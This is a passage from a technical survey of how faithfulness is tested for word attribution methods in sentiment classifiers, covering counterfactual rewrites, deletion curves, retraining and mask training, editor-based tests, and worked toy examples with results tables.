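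| Gradient times embedding, "good" or "bad" | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient times embedding, "not" | −4 | 4 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, "good" or "bad" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, "not" | −2 | 2 | 4 |

With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to "not", the word that stayed the same. The attributions add up correctly in each version, but subtracting one set from the other to find the cause of the change would identify the wrong word. This happens because the two words interact, so changing "good" to "bad" also changes what "not" contributes.

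Using the original review as the baseline avoids this. The straight line then runs from the original to the rewrite, and unchanged words have a difference of zero, so they get no attribution. In the example, "bad" gets 4 and "not" gets 0. Because the attributions always fall on the edits, this version can't show whether a classifier relies on the edited words more than on others. It only divides the change in score, which would be 0.4 for the horror film, among the edits. The words of the two versions must also line up, so insertions require padding.

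Attributions for the two versions are comparable only if they explain the same target class. If each explains the predicted class instead, the target is "negative" for "not good" and "positive" for "not bad". Gradient times embedding then assigns 4 to "not" and 2 to the adjective in both versions, so the heatmaps look identical even though the prediction has reversed.

Real rewrites may also differ from their originals in more than sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original reviews from rewritten ones, and it was right 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some of the change in a classifier's attributions could therefore come from wording typical of crowd workers.

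### Adding noise to the edited words

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) proposed a different test in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. It checks whether a set of words contains the evidence of sentiment that still holds in new kinds of text. They replaced those words in the training reviews with random words, trained a classifier on the edited reviews and tested it on ordinary reviews.

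The idea comes from a simple linear model. A hidden factor influences two measurements, x₁ and x₂, but the label depends only on x₁. For reviews, x₁ could stand for words of opinion and x₂ for words about genre. If both measurements are accurate, a least-squares fit gives x₂ a weight of zero, because x₁ already contains everything relevant to the label. Now suppose x₁ contains random noise with variance s. If every other coefficient and variance in the model is 1, the weights are

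weight of x₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s)

weight of x₂ = s / (3 + 2s)

Without noise, the weights are 1 and 0. At s = 3 they are both 1/3, and as s grows further they approach 0 and 0.5. The noise makes the fitted model rely on genre, which may predict the label in film reviews but not in restaurant reviews. Conversely, if x₁ is already noisy, adding noise to x₂ moves weight back to x₁.

Noise in the opinion words should therefore lower accuracy most on new kinds of text, while noise in the other words should lower accuracy on film reviews but do less harm elsewhere, or even help. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that extending this model to real text is speculative.

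The test covered words that workers had edited, words with high attention weights in an LSTM, and words with high gradient saliency. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after replacing all the chosen words or all the other words. The classifiers were trained on IMDb reviews, so Yelp reviews are a kind of text new to them.

| Classifier and chosen words | Noise in chosen words, IMDb | Noise in chosen words, Yelp | Noise elsewhere, IMDb | Noise elsewhere, Yelp |
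|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, human edits | −11.1 | −28.4 | −9.8 | +1.5 |
| SVM, attention | −4.2 | −4.0 | −10.5 | −5.5 |
| SVM, saliency | −10.3 | −7.7 | −8.7 | −1.3 |
| BERT, human edits | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |
| BERT, attention | +2.9 | −14.8 | −20.2 | −26.2 |
| BERT, saliency | −5.8 | −1.0 | −34.3 | −30.6 |

The SVM's results fit the theory well for human edits. Noise in the edited words reduced its Yelp accuracy by 28.4 points (28.7 in the paper's text), to barely better than guessing. Noise in all the other words raised its accuracy slightly, even though it destroyed most of each training review. BERT also lost more accuracy on Yelp than on IMDb when the noise was in the edited words, but noise in the other words did not raise its accuracy.

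People can also mark the passages that support a review's label instead of rewriting them, as they did for another set of film reviews. Adding noise to these passages lowered the accuracy on Yelp of Longformer, a relative of BERT for long texts, from 88.6 to 62.2 per cent, but adding it to the rest of the text lowered accuracy only to 84.7 per cent.

Words chosen by attention did not show the pattern. Words chosen by saliency came somewhat closer to it for the SVM, since noise in the salient words lowered accuracy on Yelp by 7.7 points and noise elsewhere lowered it by only 1.3. But the salient words mattered less on Yelp than on IMDb, the opposite of the prediction. For BERT, replacing every salient word hardly affected accuracy on Yelp, while replacing the other words reduced it almost to chance. The non-salient words therefore contained most of what BERT needed to learn the task.

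Some of these numbers may be unreliable. The SVM's accuracy on IMDb starts at 87.8 per cent in this test, but another table in the same paper gives 80.0 per cent for an SVM trained on the same 1,707 reviews. If the starting accuracy were 80.0 per cent, the loss would be about 3 points instead of 11. Replacing a tenth of BERT's salient words raised its Yelp accuracy from 83.7 to 88.3 per cent, and replacing a tenth of the other words raised it to 88.0. A little noise should not help by the same amount in both places, so BERT's starting accuracy may come from an unlucky training run. The test also doesn't separate the effect of where the noise falls from the effect of how much text it replaces, because a review usually has far more unedited words than edited ones.

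An attribution could clearly fail this test and still be faithful. The test trains a new classifier, so it measures what that classifier can learn from the remaining words, not which words an existing classifier used. If an existing classifier relies on "horror", a faithful attribution selects "horror", and adding noise to that word should improve accuracy on restaurant reviews. The attribution would then fail the test because it correctly identified the classifier's mistake. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues present the test as a way to check whether a method has found the words that cause the label to apply, and their results suggest that attention and saliency are poor substitutes for human editors in finding those words.

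### Training the gradient to follow the edits

Instead of checking whether a classifier uses the edited words, one can train it to do so. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, add a term to the training loss that compares the gradient with the direction from a review to its rewrite:

gradient loss = 1 − (g · d) / (|g| |d|)

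Here g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input vector, d is the rewrite's vector minus the original's, and the bars stand for length. The loss is 0 if g and d point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Training minimises the usual loss plus a constant times this one. The method takes two extra backward passes for each batch.

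The formula needs a sign correction that the paper does not mention. If the output is the positive score, g should point from the negative version to the positive one, whichever is the original. Without this correction, a linear classifier would have the same g direction for both versions but opposite values of d, so the two losses would always add up to 2 and training could not reduce their total. Since the paper reports improvements, its code presumably includes the correction.

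Teney and colleagues justify the loss with a Taylor expansion. With the difference written the right way round (the paper prints it reversed), the first-order estimate is

f(rewrite) − f(original) ≈ g · d

For given lengths of g and d, this is largest when they point in the same direction. A gradient aligned with the edit therefore separates the two versions as much as possible, provided the higher-order terms are small. These terms caused the errors for saturated and interacting words, but Teney and colleagues argue that they nearly vanish here because a review and its rewrite are close together by definition.

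This does not follow, because the definition requires the change to be small in meaning, not in distance. The paper's inputs are feature vectors, generally the output of a pretrained image or text encoder. An encoder that represents sentiment well should put a positive review and its negative rewrite far apart, even if they differ by one word. The pair would be close only to the extent that the encoder failed to capture sentiment, which is what the classifier has to predict.

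The model in the sentiment experiment cuts each text to 32 tokens, averages their vectors and applies a linear classifier. The class score is linear in the average vector, so the first-order estimate is exact however far apart the two versions are. This avoids the difficulty, but it also means the experiment cannot test the premise. If a rewrite only replaces words, the unedited words cancel in d, leaving the new words' vectors minus the old ones, divided by the number of words. The extra loss therefore turns the classifier's weights towards the difference between words such as "gripping" and "tedious", and an unedited word such as "horror" has no effect on it.

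| Training | IMDb, original | IMDb, rewritten | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 82.6 | 55.3 | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 |
| Originals and rewrites | 82.0 | 88.7 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 |
| With gradient loss | 83.8 | 91.2 | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 |
| With gradient loss, random pairs | 49.2 | 52.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 | 57.4 |

Adding the rewrites to the training data had the largest effect, raising accuracy on rewritten reviews by 33.4 points. The gradient loss added another 0.8 to 2.5 points on the five test sets. On the 488 IMDb test pairs, this meant that about 9 more originals and 12 more rewrites were classified correctly. Accuracy rose on all five test sets, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the effect is small.

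The bottom row shows the results when reviews are paired at random. Teney and colleagues take the poor performance as confirmation that the true pairs contain useful information. Random pairing is a weak control, however, because they multiplied the gradient loss by 20, and a heavily weighted loss with random target directions would damage almost any classifier. A comparison with a milder penalty that ignores the pairs would show more clearly what the pairs contribute.

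Teney and colleagues report accuracy, not attributions, but we can work out how attributions in this model would behave from the formula. Every word in a text has the same gradient, so saliency would give all words the same score even after the new training. Gradient times embedding could change, with larger scores for opinion words and smaller ones for genre words. It would then agree better with the human edits because the classifier had changed, not because the method had become more faithful.

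### Showing a language model the rewrite

People who use a language model through a company's service see only its text output, so they can't compute gradients, but they can ask the model which words mattered. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether a rewrite of the review improves the answer. They used two models from 2024, LLaMA3-70B and GPT-4o, on 100 reviews from each of three datasets.

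In the direct version, the model labelled a review and listed its most important words. In a second version, the model labelled the review, rewrote it with as few changes as possible to reverse the sentiment, and then labelled the rewrite. If the label had changed, the model was given both texts and listed the words in the original that had led to its first label. In a third version, it listed the words before rewriting the review and could revise the list afterwards.

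To score a list of words, Tan, Cheung and colleagues masked them in the review and asked the same model to fill the gaps so that the sentiment reversed. They then asked it to classify the result. The score is the share of reviews whose label changed. The table compares the direct version with the one in which the model was given the rewrite before naming any words.

| Dataset and number of words named | LLaMA3-70B, direct | LLaMA3-70B, with rewrite | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, with rewrite |
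|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Amazon, 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| SST-2, 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| SST-2, 2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| IMDb, 3 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| IMDb, 5 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The rewrite helped or made no difference in every row, but the largest improvement was only eight of the 100 reviews in a dataset. There was almost no room for improvement on the short Amazon reviews. Revising an earlier list gave less consistent results and sometimes did worse than asking directly.

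The score also favours the method it is meant to judge, because it rewards a model for identifying words whose replacement reverses a review's sentiment, and a model that has just rewritten the review has already found one such set. Tan, Cheung and colleagues write that the measure is new to their knowledge, but *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) had already used an automatic editor in a similar way to test attributions.

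Replacing a word can also reverse the sentiment even if that word did not contribute to the original label. In "the acting is always good", replacing "always" with "never" reverses the sentiment, but removing "always" hardly changes the meaning. A model that ranked "always" as its most important word would get a perfect score for this sentence, even if "good" alone had determined the label.

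## Testing faithfulness by deleting words

Deletion tests rank a text's words by attribution, remove the highest-ranked words together, and record how far the prediction falls. A method counts as more faithful if removing its top words lowers the prediction more. These tests are coarser than comparing each word's attribution with a separate run of the classifier, because they use only the ranking of the words. But the word-by-word comparison gives many numbers for each text and no overall measure of the method.

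### Deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A deletion curve plots the classifier's output against the number of words removed, beginning with the highest-ranked word. With a good ranking, it should fall steeply at the start. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two related measures for a set r of top-ranked words:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without r)

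sufficiency = p(full text) − p(r alone)

Here p is the probability of the class the model predicted for the full text. A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because removing its top words lowers p substantially, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words leaves p almost unchanged. Both depend on the size of r, so DeYoung and colleagues average them over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Another measure, which DeYoung and colleagues credit to Serrano and Smith, is how many of the top words must be erased before the predicted label changes, given as a count or as a share of the words in the text.

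The toy classifier labels "the film is not good" negative with a probability of 0.88. For the negative class, gradient times embedding assigns a score of 4 to "not", 2 to "good" and 0 to each of the other words.

| Top words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| not, good | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

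Removing "not" flips the label, so the share of words that must be removed to flip it is one in five. Removing "good" as well brings the probability back up to 0.50, because the remaining words carry no sentiment. The average drop over removing one, two, three, four and five words is 0.46. An attribution that ranked "good" first would give an average drop of 0.38, and the label would never flip, because the score would stay at 0.

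### Extracting sentences from reviews

Denil and colleagues ran an early test of sufficiency in 2014, using whole sentences. They ranked the sentences of each IMDb test review by the absolute value of gradient times embedding and kept only the top ones. They then used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple word-frequency model trained on full reviews, to label the shortened reviews. Its accuracy on the full reviews was 83.04 per cent.

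| Sentences kept | Ranked by the convolutional network | Ranked by a shallow network | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 per cent | 82.74 | 81.98 | 79.79 |
| Up to 20 per cent | 82.84 | 79.70 | 73.20 |
| Two | 81.71 | 80.39 | 74.48 |

A fifth of the sentences was therefore almost as good as the whole review. Keeping only the first and last sentences, a common rule of thumb, gave 68.62 per cent, worse than keeping two random sentences. Many reviews open with the plot or with where the reviewer saw the film.

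Naive Bayes did the labelling, so the test shows that the extracted sentences contain evidence of sentiment that another classifier can use. The convolutional network may have relied on something else. The comparison with the shallow network doesn't test the attribution method either, because Denil and colleagues ranked the sentences the same way for both networks.

### Removing up to three words from a sentence

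Later tests fed the shortened text back into the network that produced the attributions. Arras and colleagues (2017) did this with Li and colleagues' bidirectional LSTM, using the 1,849 Treebank test sentences of at least ten words. They set up to five word vectors per sentence to zero. Arras, Osman and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 with more methods, removing one, two or three words. They computed all attributions once, on the original sentence, with the true class as the target.

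The experiment removed the highest-scored words from sentences that the network classified correctly, which should lower accuracy. It also removed the lowest-scored words from misclassified sentences. These words should count most against the true class, so removing them should correct some of the errors.

The scores are changes in accuracy, rescaled so that removing random words scores 0 and removing the words chosen by occlusion, measured as a change in probability, scores 100. Higher is better in both columns.

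| Method | Highest-scored words, correct sentences | Lowest-scored words, misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (squared L2 norm) | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient times embedding | 66 | 31 |
| Relevance propagation, none to the gate | 97 | 49 |
| Relevance propagation, equal split | −3 | 3 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Occlusion, class score | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |

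Contextual decomposition splits an LSTM's internal state into a part due to the chosen word and a part due to the rest of the text.

The −18 makes saliency look worse than it is. Saliency is never negative, so its lowest scores go to words that hardly affect the output, such as "of" and "the", rather than to words that count against the true class. Removing these low-scoring words leaves the wrong label in place. Every sentence in this half starts out misclassified, so accuracy can only rise, and random removal sometimes raises it by deleting a word that caused the error. Saliency falls below random partly because it is fairly good at identifying words that don't matter. The 35 in the other column is a fairer measure of how well it finds important words.

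Gradient times embedding, which has a sign, does better in both columns but still much worse than the best relevance propagation rule. The choice of rule matters a great deal, since splitting relevance equally between a gate and the value it multiplies was no better than chance.

Part of the gap in the second column may come from the choice of output. Occlusion drops from 100 to 50 when it uses the true class's score instead of its probability. With five classes, a word can also lower the true class's probability by raising a competing class's score, which the true class's score doesn't reflect. Both gradient methods used the class score. Differentiating the probability might have improved gradient times embedding, but Arras, Osman and colleagues did not try it.

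### Conflicting results on transformers

DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark has seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. One contains long film reviews, for which the classifier was BERT followed by an LSTM. The next table compares attention weights, gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. The last column shows agreement with the marked passages.

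| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both deletion measures. The three real methods rank in exactly the opposite order on comprehensiveness and on agreement with humans, which measures plausibility.

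Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, came to the opposite conclusion about LIME. They trained BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM on film reviews, tweets and pairs of sentences. They then masked 10 to 100 per cent of the words, in steps of 10 and in order of attribution, and measured the area under the curve of performance loss. Gradient methods did best, while LIME, occlusion and a sampled version of the Shapley method were considerably less faithful by this measure, and slower.

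The winning gradient scores differed from the ordinary gradient-times-embedding product. Atanasova and colleagues multiplied gradient and embedding entry by entry, then took either the mean or the L2 norm of the results. The mean is the dot product divided by the number of dimensions, so it ranks words in the same order. The L2 norm has no sign and does not estimate the effect of removing a word. For BERT on tweets, the mean scored 0.31 and the L2 norm 0.75, averaged over the five properties they tested, including deletion. Cancellation between positive and negative entries is the more likely cause of the mean's lower score. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging many values smooths out the differences between words, but dividing every score by the same number cannot change the ranking.

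### What the tests assume

To get from "this method's top words did the most damage" to "this method is the most faithful", one has to assume several things:

- A faithful attribution ranks words in the order that does the most damage.
- The prediction changes because the classifier has lost evidence, not because the text has become unnatural.
- The test does not favour methods that resemble it.
- If the comparison covers several classifiers, a given score means the same for each of them.

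People have challenged all four.

### Does a faithful attribution give the most damaging order?

When words interact, an attribution can be exactly right about the effect of removing each word alone and still not produce the highest possible average drop. In the toy example, gradient times embedding is exactly right in this sense, but its average drop is 0.46, well below the maximum of 0.69. Reaching the maximum requires removing "not" first and "good" last, which keeps the text positive for as long as possible. Redundant words cause a similar problem.

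Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normalized AOPC* that one kind of test has two requirements that no attribution can meet together when words interact. Each word's attribution must equal the effect of removing that word alone, and the attributions of a group of words must add up to the effect of removing the whole group.

The usual fix is to recompute the attributions after every deletion. After "not" is deleted, gradient times embedding gives "good" −2 for the negative class, so "good" moves to the end of the ranking and the average drop rises to 0.69. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) tested recomputation in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, using an artificial task with 16 inputs, four of which were informative and interchangeable. Recomputing after each deletion matched the ideal removal order, while keeping the original scores did worse.

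The reply defends the method but not the individual heatmap. A user who asks why a classifier labelled a review negative sees one set of scores, computed on the full text, and a test that recomputes the scores no longer evaluates that set.

### Lost evidence or unnatural text?

Removing a single word already makes a text less like the classifier's training data, and deletion tests make this problem worse because they remove many words. A film review with a third of its words masked is unlike anything in an ordinary training set.

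To measure how much the removal method matters, Hase and colleagues removed random words from test sentences in five ways and compared the classifiers' accuracy. On SST-2, BERT was up to 10.5 points less accurate when they replaced the words with zero vectors than when they used mask tokens. RoBERTa was up to 4.7 points less accurate when they cut the words out than when they blocked attention to them. The same words were missing each time, so lost evidence cannot explain the differences. For an ordinary classifier, they recommend using mask tokens or blocking attention.

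This weakens the simplest form of the deletion test, but some comparisons are still useful. All methods are tested on the same kind of damaged text, and deleting random words gives a baseline for how much the damage alone affects the classifier. However, one method may happen to pick words whose absence changes the classifier's output for reasons unrelated to what the classifier learned. Researchers have tried two remedies.

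Hooker and colleagues devised a test for image classifiers in 2019 that retrains the model after each round of deletion, and Madsen, Meade and colleagues adapted it to text. They mask the 10 per cent of words with the highest attributions in every text, train a new classifier on the masked texts and test it. They then compute new attributions with the new classifier, mask another 10 per cent, and repeat. Because each new classifier is trained on masked texts, a larger drop in performance than with random masking means that the masked words must have contained useful evidence.

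The score is the area between the two performance curves, as a percentage of the area one would get if performance fell immediately to its level on fully masked text:

score = 100 × (area between random curve and method's curve) / (area between random curve and fully masked level)

A score of 0 is no better than random. For the sentiment datasets, the results were:

| Method | LSTM, Treebank | LSTM, IMDb | RoBERTa, Treebank | RoBERTa, IMDb |
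|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 7.6 | 3.1 | 26.1 | 25.4 |
| Gradient times embedding, absolute value | 28.0 | 28.4 | 18.6 | 16.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 37.8 | 32.5 | 32.9 | 35.1 |
| Attention weights | 15.7 | 29.8 | – | – |

On both datasets, gradient times embedding beats the gradient norm for the LSTM and loses to it for RoBERTa. This fits Arras, Osman and colleagues' result on an LSTM, and may also explain why the unsigned scores did well on BERT in Atanasova and colleagues' study. Integrated Gradients has the highest score in every column, but it came last on each of three artificial question-answering tasks, so its lead may be specific to sentiment. Madsen, Meade and colleagues conclude that no general recommendation is possible and that one has to test the methods on the model and task at hand.

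A drawback of retraining is that each step trains a new classifier, as in Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues' noise test, so the scores describe a type of network rather than the particular model someone wants explained.

The masks can also reveal the label. Because the attributions explain the true class, a method may mask "bad" in negative reviews but leave it in positive ones, where it counts against the label. The new classifier can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. Madsen, Meade and colleagues argue that this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

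Hase and colleagues trained one classifier to accept masked texts by adding a second copy of every training text, with the same label, in which only a random 5 to 50 per cent of the words remained. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words, and how the words were removed then made almost no difference.

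It also lowered many deletion scores. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the best comprehensiveness that a random search found fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues argue that high scores are too easy to get with an ordinary classifier, since deleting some combination of words will push its confidence to one extreme or the other.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of masking. In each training batch, they left half of the texts intact and masked between 0 and 100 per cent of the words in the other half. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce RoBERTa's performance on complete texts. On fully masked texts, an ordinary RoBERTa classifier did worse than always guessing the most common class, and the new training fixed this. The researchers also compared the network's internal activations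 on test texts, masked in the order each attribution method gave, with its activations on randomly masked texts. They found no consistent sign that the test texts were unusual, though this check cannot prove that they were not.

The next table gives their results for SST-2, with attributions recomputed as the masking progressed. Each number is the average gap, in percentage points, between the classifier's performance under random masking and its performance under masking by that method. The signed versions mask the words that most support the label first, and the absolute versions first mask the words with the largest effect in either direction.

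| Method | Signed | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | – | 12.2 |
| Gradient times embedding | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Beam search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | – |

Leave-one-out is far ahead of the gradient methods in the signed column, but only slightly ahead in the absolute one. Much of its advantage therefore comes from identifying which words support the label. Ranking words by absolute score also removes words that count against the label, which helps the classifier.

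Signed gradient times embedding did worse than random masking, although the same product scored 66 on the LSTM. This may be because RoBERTa, like BERT, normalises its token vectors, which distorts the estimate. The three absolute gradient scores rank in the same order as in the retraining test on RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients, gradient norm, gradient times embedding. Two quite different remedies for unnatural text therefore give the same order for sentiment, though their results differ on one of the question-answering tasks.

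Mask training suits someone who is about to train a classifier, but a developer with an existing model would have to replace it with one that may use the words differently. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also could not measure whether mask training itself made attributions more faithful, because they considered the test invalid on the ordinary classifier.

### Methods that resemble the test

Occlusion is itself a deletion test on one word at a time, so it would be expected to do well on deletion tests. Arras, Osman and colleagues set its score to 100 for this reason. Edin and colleagues note that critics call the tests themselves attribution methods, so a high score may only mean that the method being tested is similar to the test.

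Hase and colleagues compared explanation methods, including some that search directly for a good score, and allowed each about 1,000 passes through the network per explanation. Trying random sets of words and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, and a purpose-built search did better still. The beam search in the table above also optimises the test score directly, so its first place shows how high the score can go but isn't independent evidence of faithfulness.

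One good reply is that a method doesn't have to resemble the deletion test to score highly on it. Relevance propagation deletes no words and still scored 97 on the LSTM, which is more informative than occlusion's 100.

A deletion test that favours occlusion is biased only if one wants to measure something other than the effect of deleting words. If a developer wants to know what the classifier would do without certain words, a method that measures exactly this should score best. The objection that the test is biased is reasonable when people take the score as evidence of faithfulness in general, including how the model would respond to a replaced word or a rewritten review.

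A method that resembles the test does not always score well either. Occlusion did poorly in Atanasova and colleagues' study, where it replaced words with zeros but the test replaced them with mask tokens. Leave-one-out did very well in Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's study, where both the method and the test used mask tokens. The studies differ in other ways too, but a method probably scores better when it replaces words with the same thing as the test. Integrated Gradients probably also scores better when its baseline matches the test's replacement.

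### Comparing scores across classifiers

Researchers often use deletion scores to claim that one classifier is easier to explain than another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare scores in this way, and they show with small examples why it can mislead. Consider two linear classifiers with four inputs, all equal to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

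Both classifiers output 1, and their weights are the correct attributions. Removing the inputs of f₁ one at a time, from largest weight to smallest, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂ the total drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. f₂ scores higher only because it depends mostly on one input.

Interactions between inputs have a larger effect. Suppose one classifier adds 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present and 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is present, and another adds the same amounts only if both inputs in the pair are present. The best possible deletion order scores 0.60 on the first classifier and the worst possible order scores 0.65 on the second, so a perfect ranking for one model can look worse than the worst ranking for another.

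The highest attainable score differs just as much between trained networks. On short Yelp reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDb and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but far below it for the BERT model.

The proposed remedy rescales each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of removal can reach:

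normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The paper's main formula subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest. In "the film is not good", the possible range is 0.15 to 0.69, so the gradient-times-embedding score of 0.46 becomes 0.57. A score below 1 does not necessarily mean that any single word's attribution is wrong.

Trying every deletion order is possible only for the shortest texts, so Edin and colleagues estimate the limits with beam search. With BERT, this took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for one of 512.

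They then used Kendall's τ to compare rankings before and after the correction. For attribution methods within one model, τ was 0.90 to 0.99 on the three sentiment datasets, so the correction hardly matters when choosing a method for a given classifier. For models ranked by sufficiency, τ was only 0.43 on SST-2, so more than a quarter of model pairs switched order. Rankings by comprehensiveness were more stable, with τ between 0.87 and 0.93.

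Large differences between models remained after the correction. DecompX, a method designed for transformers, was the best of the eight tested. Its normalised comprehensiveness on Yelp reviews was 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDb and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Edin and colleagues suspect that words interact more in RoBERTa, which would break the methods' simplifying assumptions, but they did not test this. Their experiments also mask words in ordinary classifiers, so normalising the scores does not solve the problem of unnatural text.

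In one of the eleven studies, Hase and colleagues found lower scores after mask training. This is good evidence that the attainable range of scores had changed, but not that attributions had become less faithful.

### How often the measures disagree

DeYoung and colleagues report comprehensiveness and sufficiency for attention, gradients and LIME on seven datasets, which gives 21 pairwise comparisons between methods. By a rough count, the two measures give the same order in 16 comparisons and opposite orders in 5. The five disagreements are all between gradients and attention, each on a different dataset, and one is on the film reviews. In all five, gradients score better on comprehensiveness and attention scores better on sufficiency.

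*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) also observes that the measures can contradict each other, though it doesn't give a single rate of disagreement. It proposes judging them by their "diagnosticity", the probability that a measure gives the higher score to the more faithful of two attributions.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports an average diagnosticity of 0.394 for a normalised form of comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency. Guessing would give 0.5 if there were no ties. The paper's own versions of these measures, which account for the size of each word's attribution, scored 0.529 and 0.462 respectively. The paper also reports the unexpected finding that different measures rank the attribution methods differently.

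These figures depend on knowing which of two attributions is more faithful, and nobody knows this for certain for an ordinary trained network. A sound measure would get a low score if some of the supposedly better attributions were not better. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) addresses this problem by editing the model, and applies the same idea to explanations written in words. If a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because it has stored that she is a singer, an explanation that cites her album sales is unfaithful, and a good measure should score it lower than one that cites her occupation.

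## Testing faithfulness with fluent edits and planted cues

Deletion tests damage the text, and nobody knows the correct ranking of words for an ordinary trained network. Some researchers avoid the damage by replacing the top-ranked words with fluent new text. Others build cases in which they know beforehand which words matter.

### Letting an editor rewrite the top-ranked words

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, uses two language models. The predictor labels texts, and the attributions are meant to explain its labels. The editor rewrites parts of the texts. To train the editor, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mask a random 5 to 50 per cent of each training text and show the editor the masked text, the label and the original. The editor learns to fill the gaps with words that fit both the context and the label. The test then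 has four steps:

1. The predictor labels a text, and an attribution method ranks its tokens.
2. A program masks the top 10 per cent of the tokens.
3. The editor receives the masked text with the opposite label and fills the gaps.
4. The predictor labels the new text. If the label has not flipped, the program masks another 10 per cent of the original tokens and tries again, up to 50 per cent.

A method's score is the average percentage of tokens masked, with any text whose label never flips counted as 50%. A lower score is considered better because a method that finds the words the predictor relies on should need fewer changes to flip the label.

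The table gives results for 200 SST-2 sentences, using the smallest of three editors (1.4 billion parameters). The predictor is Gemma-2b, either fine-tuned on SST-2 or with general instruction tuning. Erasure sets one token's vector to zero, and KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the predictor's outputs on altered copies of the text.

| Method | Fine-tuned, tokens masked (%) | Fine-tuned, labels flipped (%) | Instruction-tuned, tokens masked (%) | Instruction-tuned, labels flipped (%) |
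|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency (L1 norm) | 33.5 | 67.5 | 41.4 | 34.5 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 56.5 | 40.8 | 29.5 |
| Gradient times embedding | 40.5 | 32.0 | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 22.0 | 43.6 | 28.0 |
| Random | 44.6 | 22.5 | 44.8 | 21.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 18.5 | 44.7 | 23.5 |

Saliency did best on the fine-tuned model, and Integrated Gradients did no better than picking tokens at random. The two larger editors gave much the same scores. For the instruction-tuned model, scores ranged only from 40.8 to 44.8, so no method helped much. The fine-tuned results also depended on the task. Saliency again did best on IMDb, but on news topics with the smallest editor, every method scored within about two points of random.

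Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an edited text as unnatural if the predictor gave it a lower likelihood than 99 per cent of the original sentences. For the instruction-tuned model, replacing the tokens chosen by saliency with mask tokens made 94.8 per cent of the texts unnatural. Deleting those tokens made 19.9 per cent unnatural, and the three editors made between 1.4 and 8.3 per cent unnatural. About 1 per cent of the original sentences count as unnatural under this definition, so the best editor's texts were nearly as natural as the originals.

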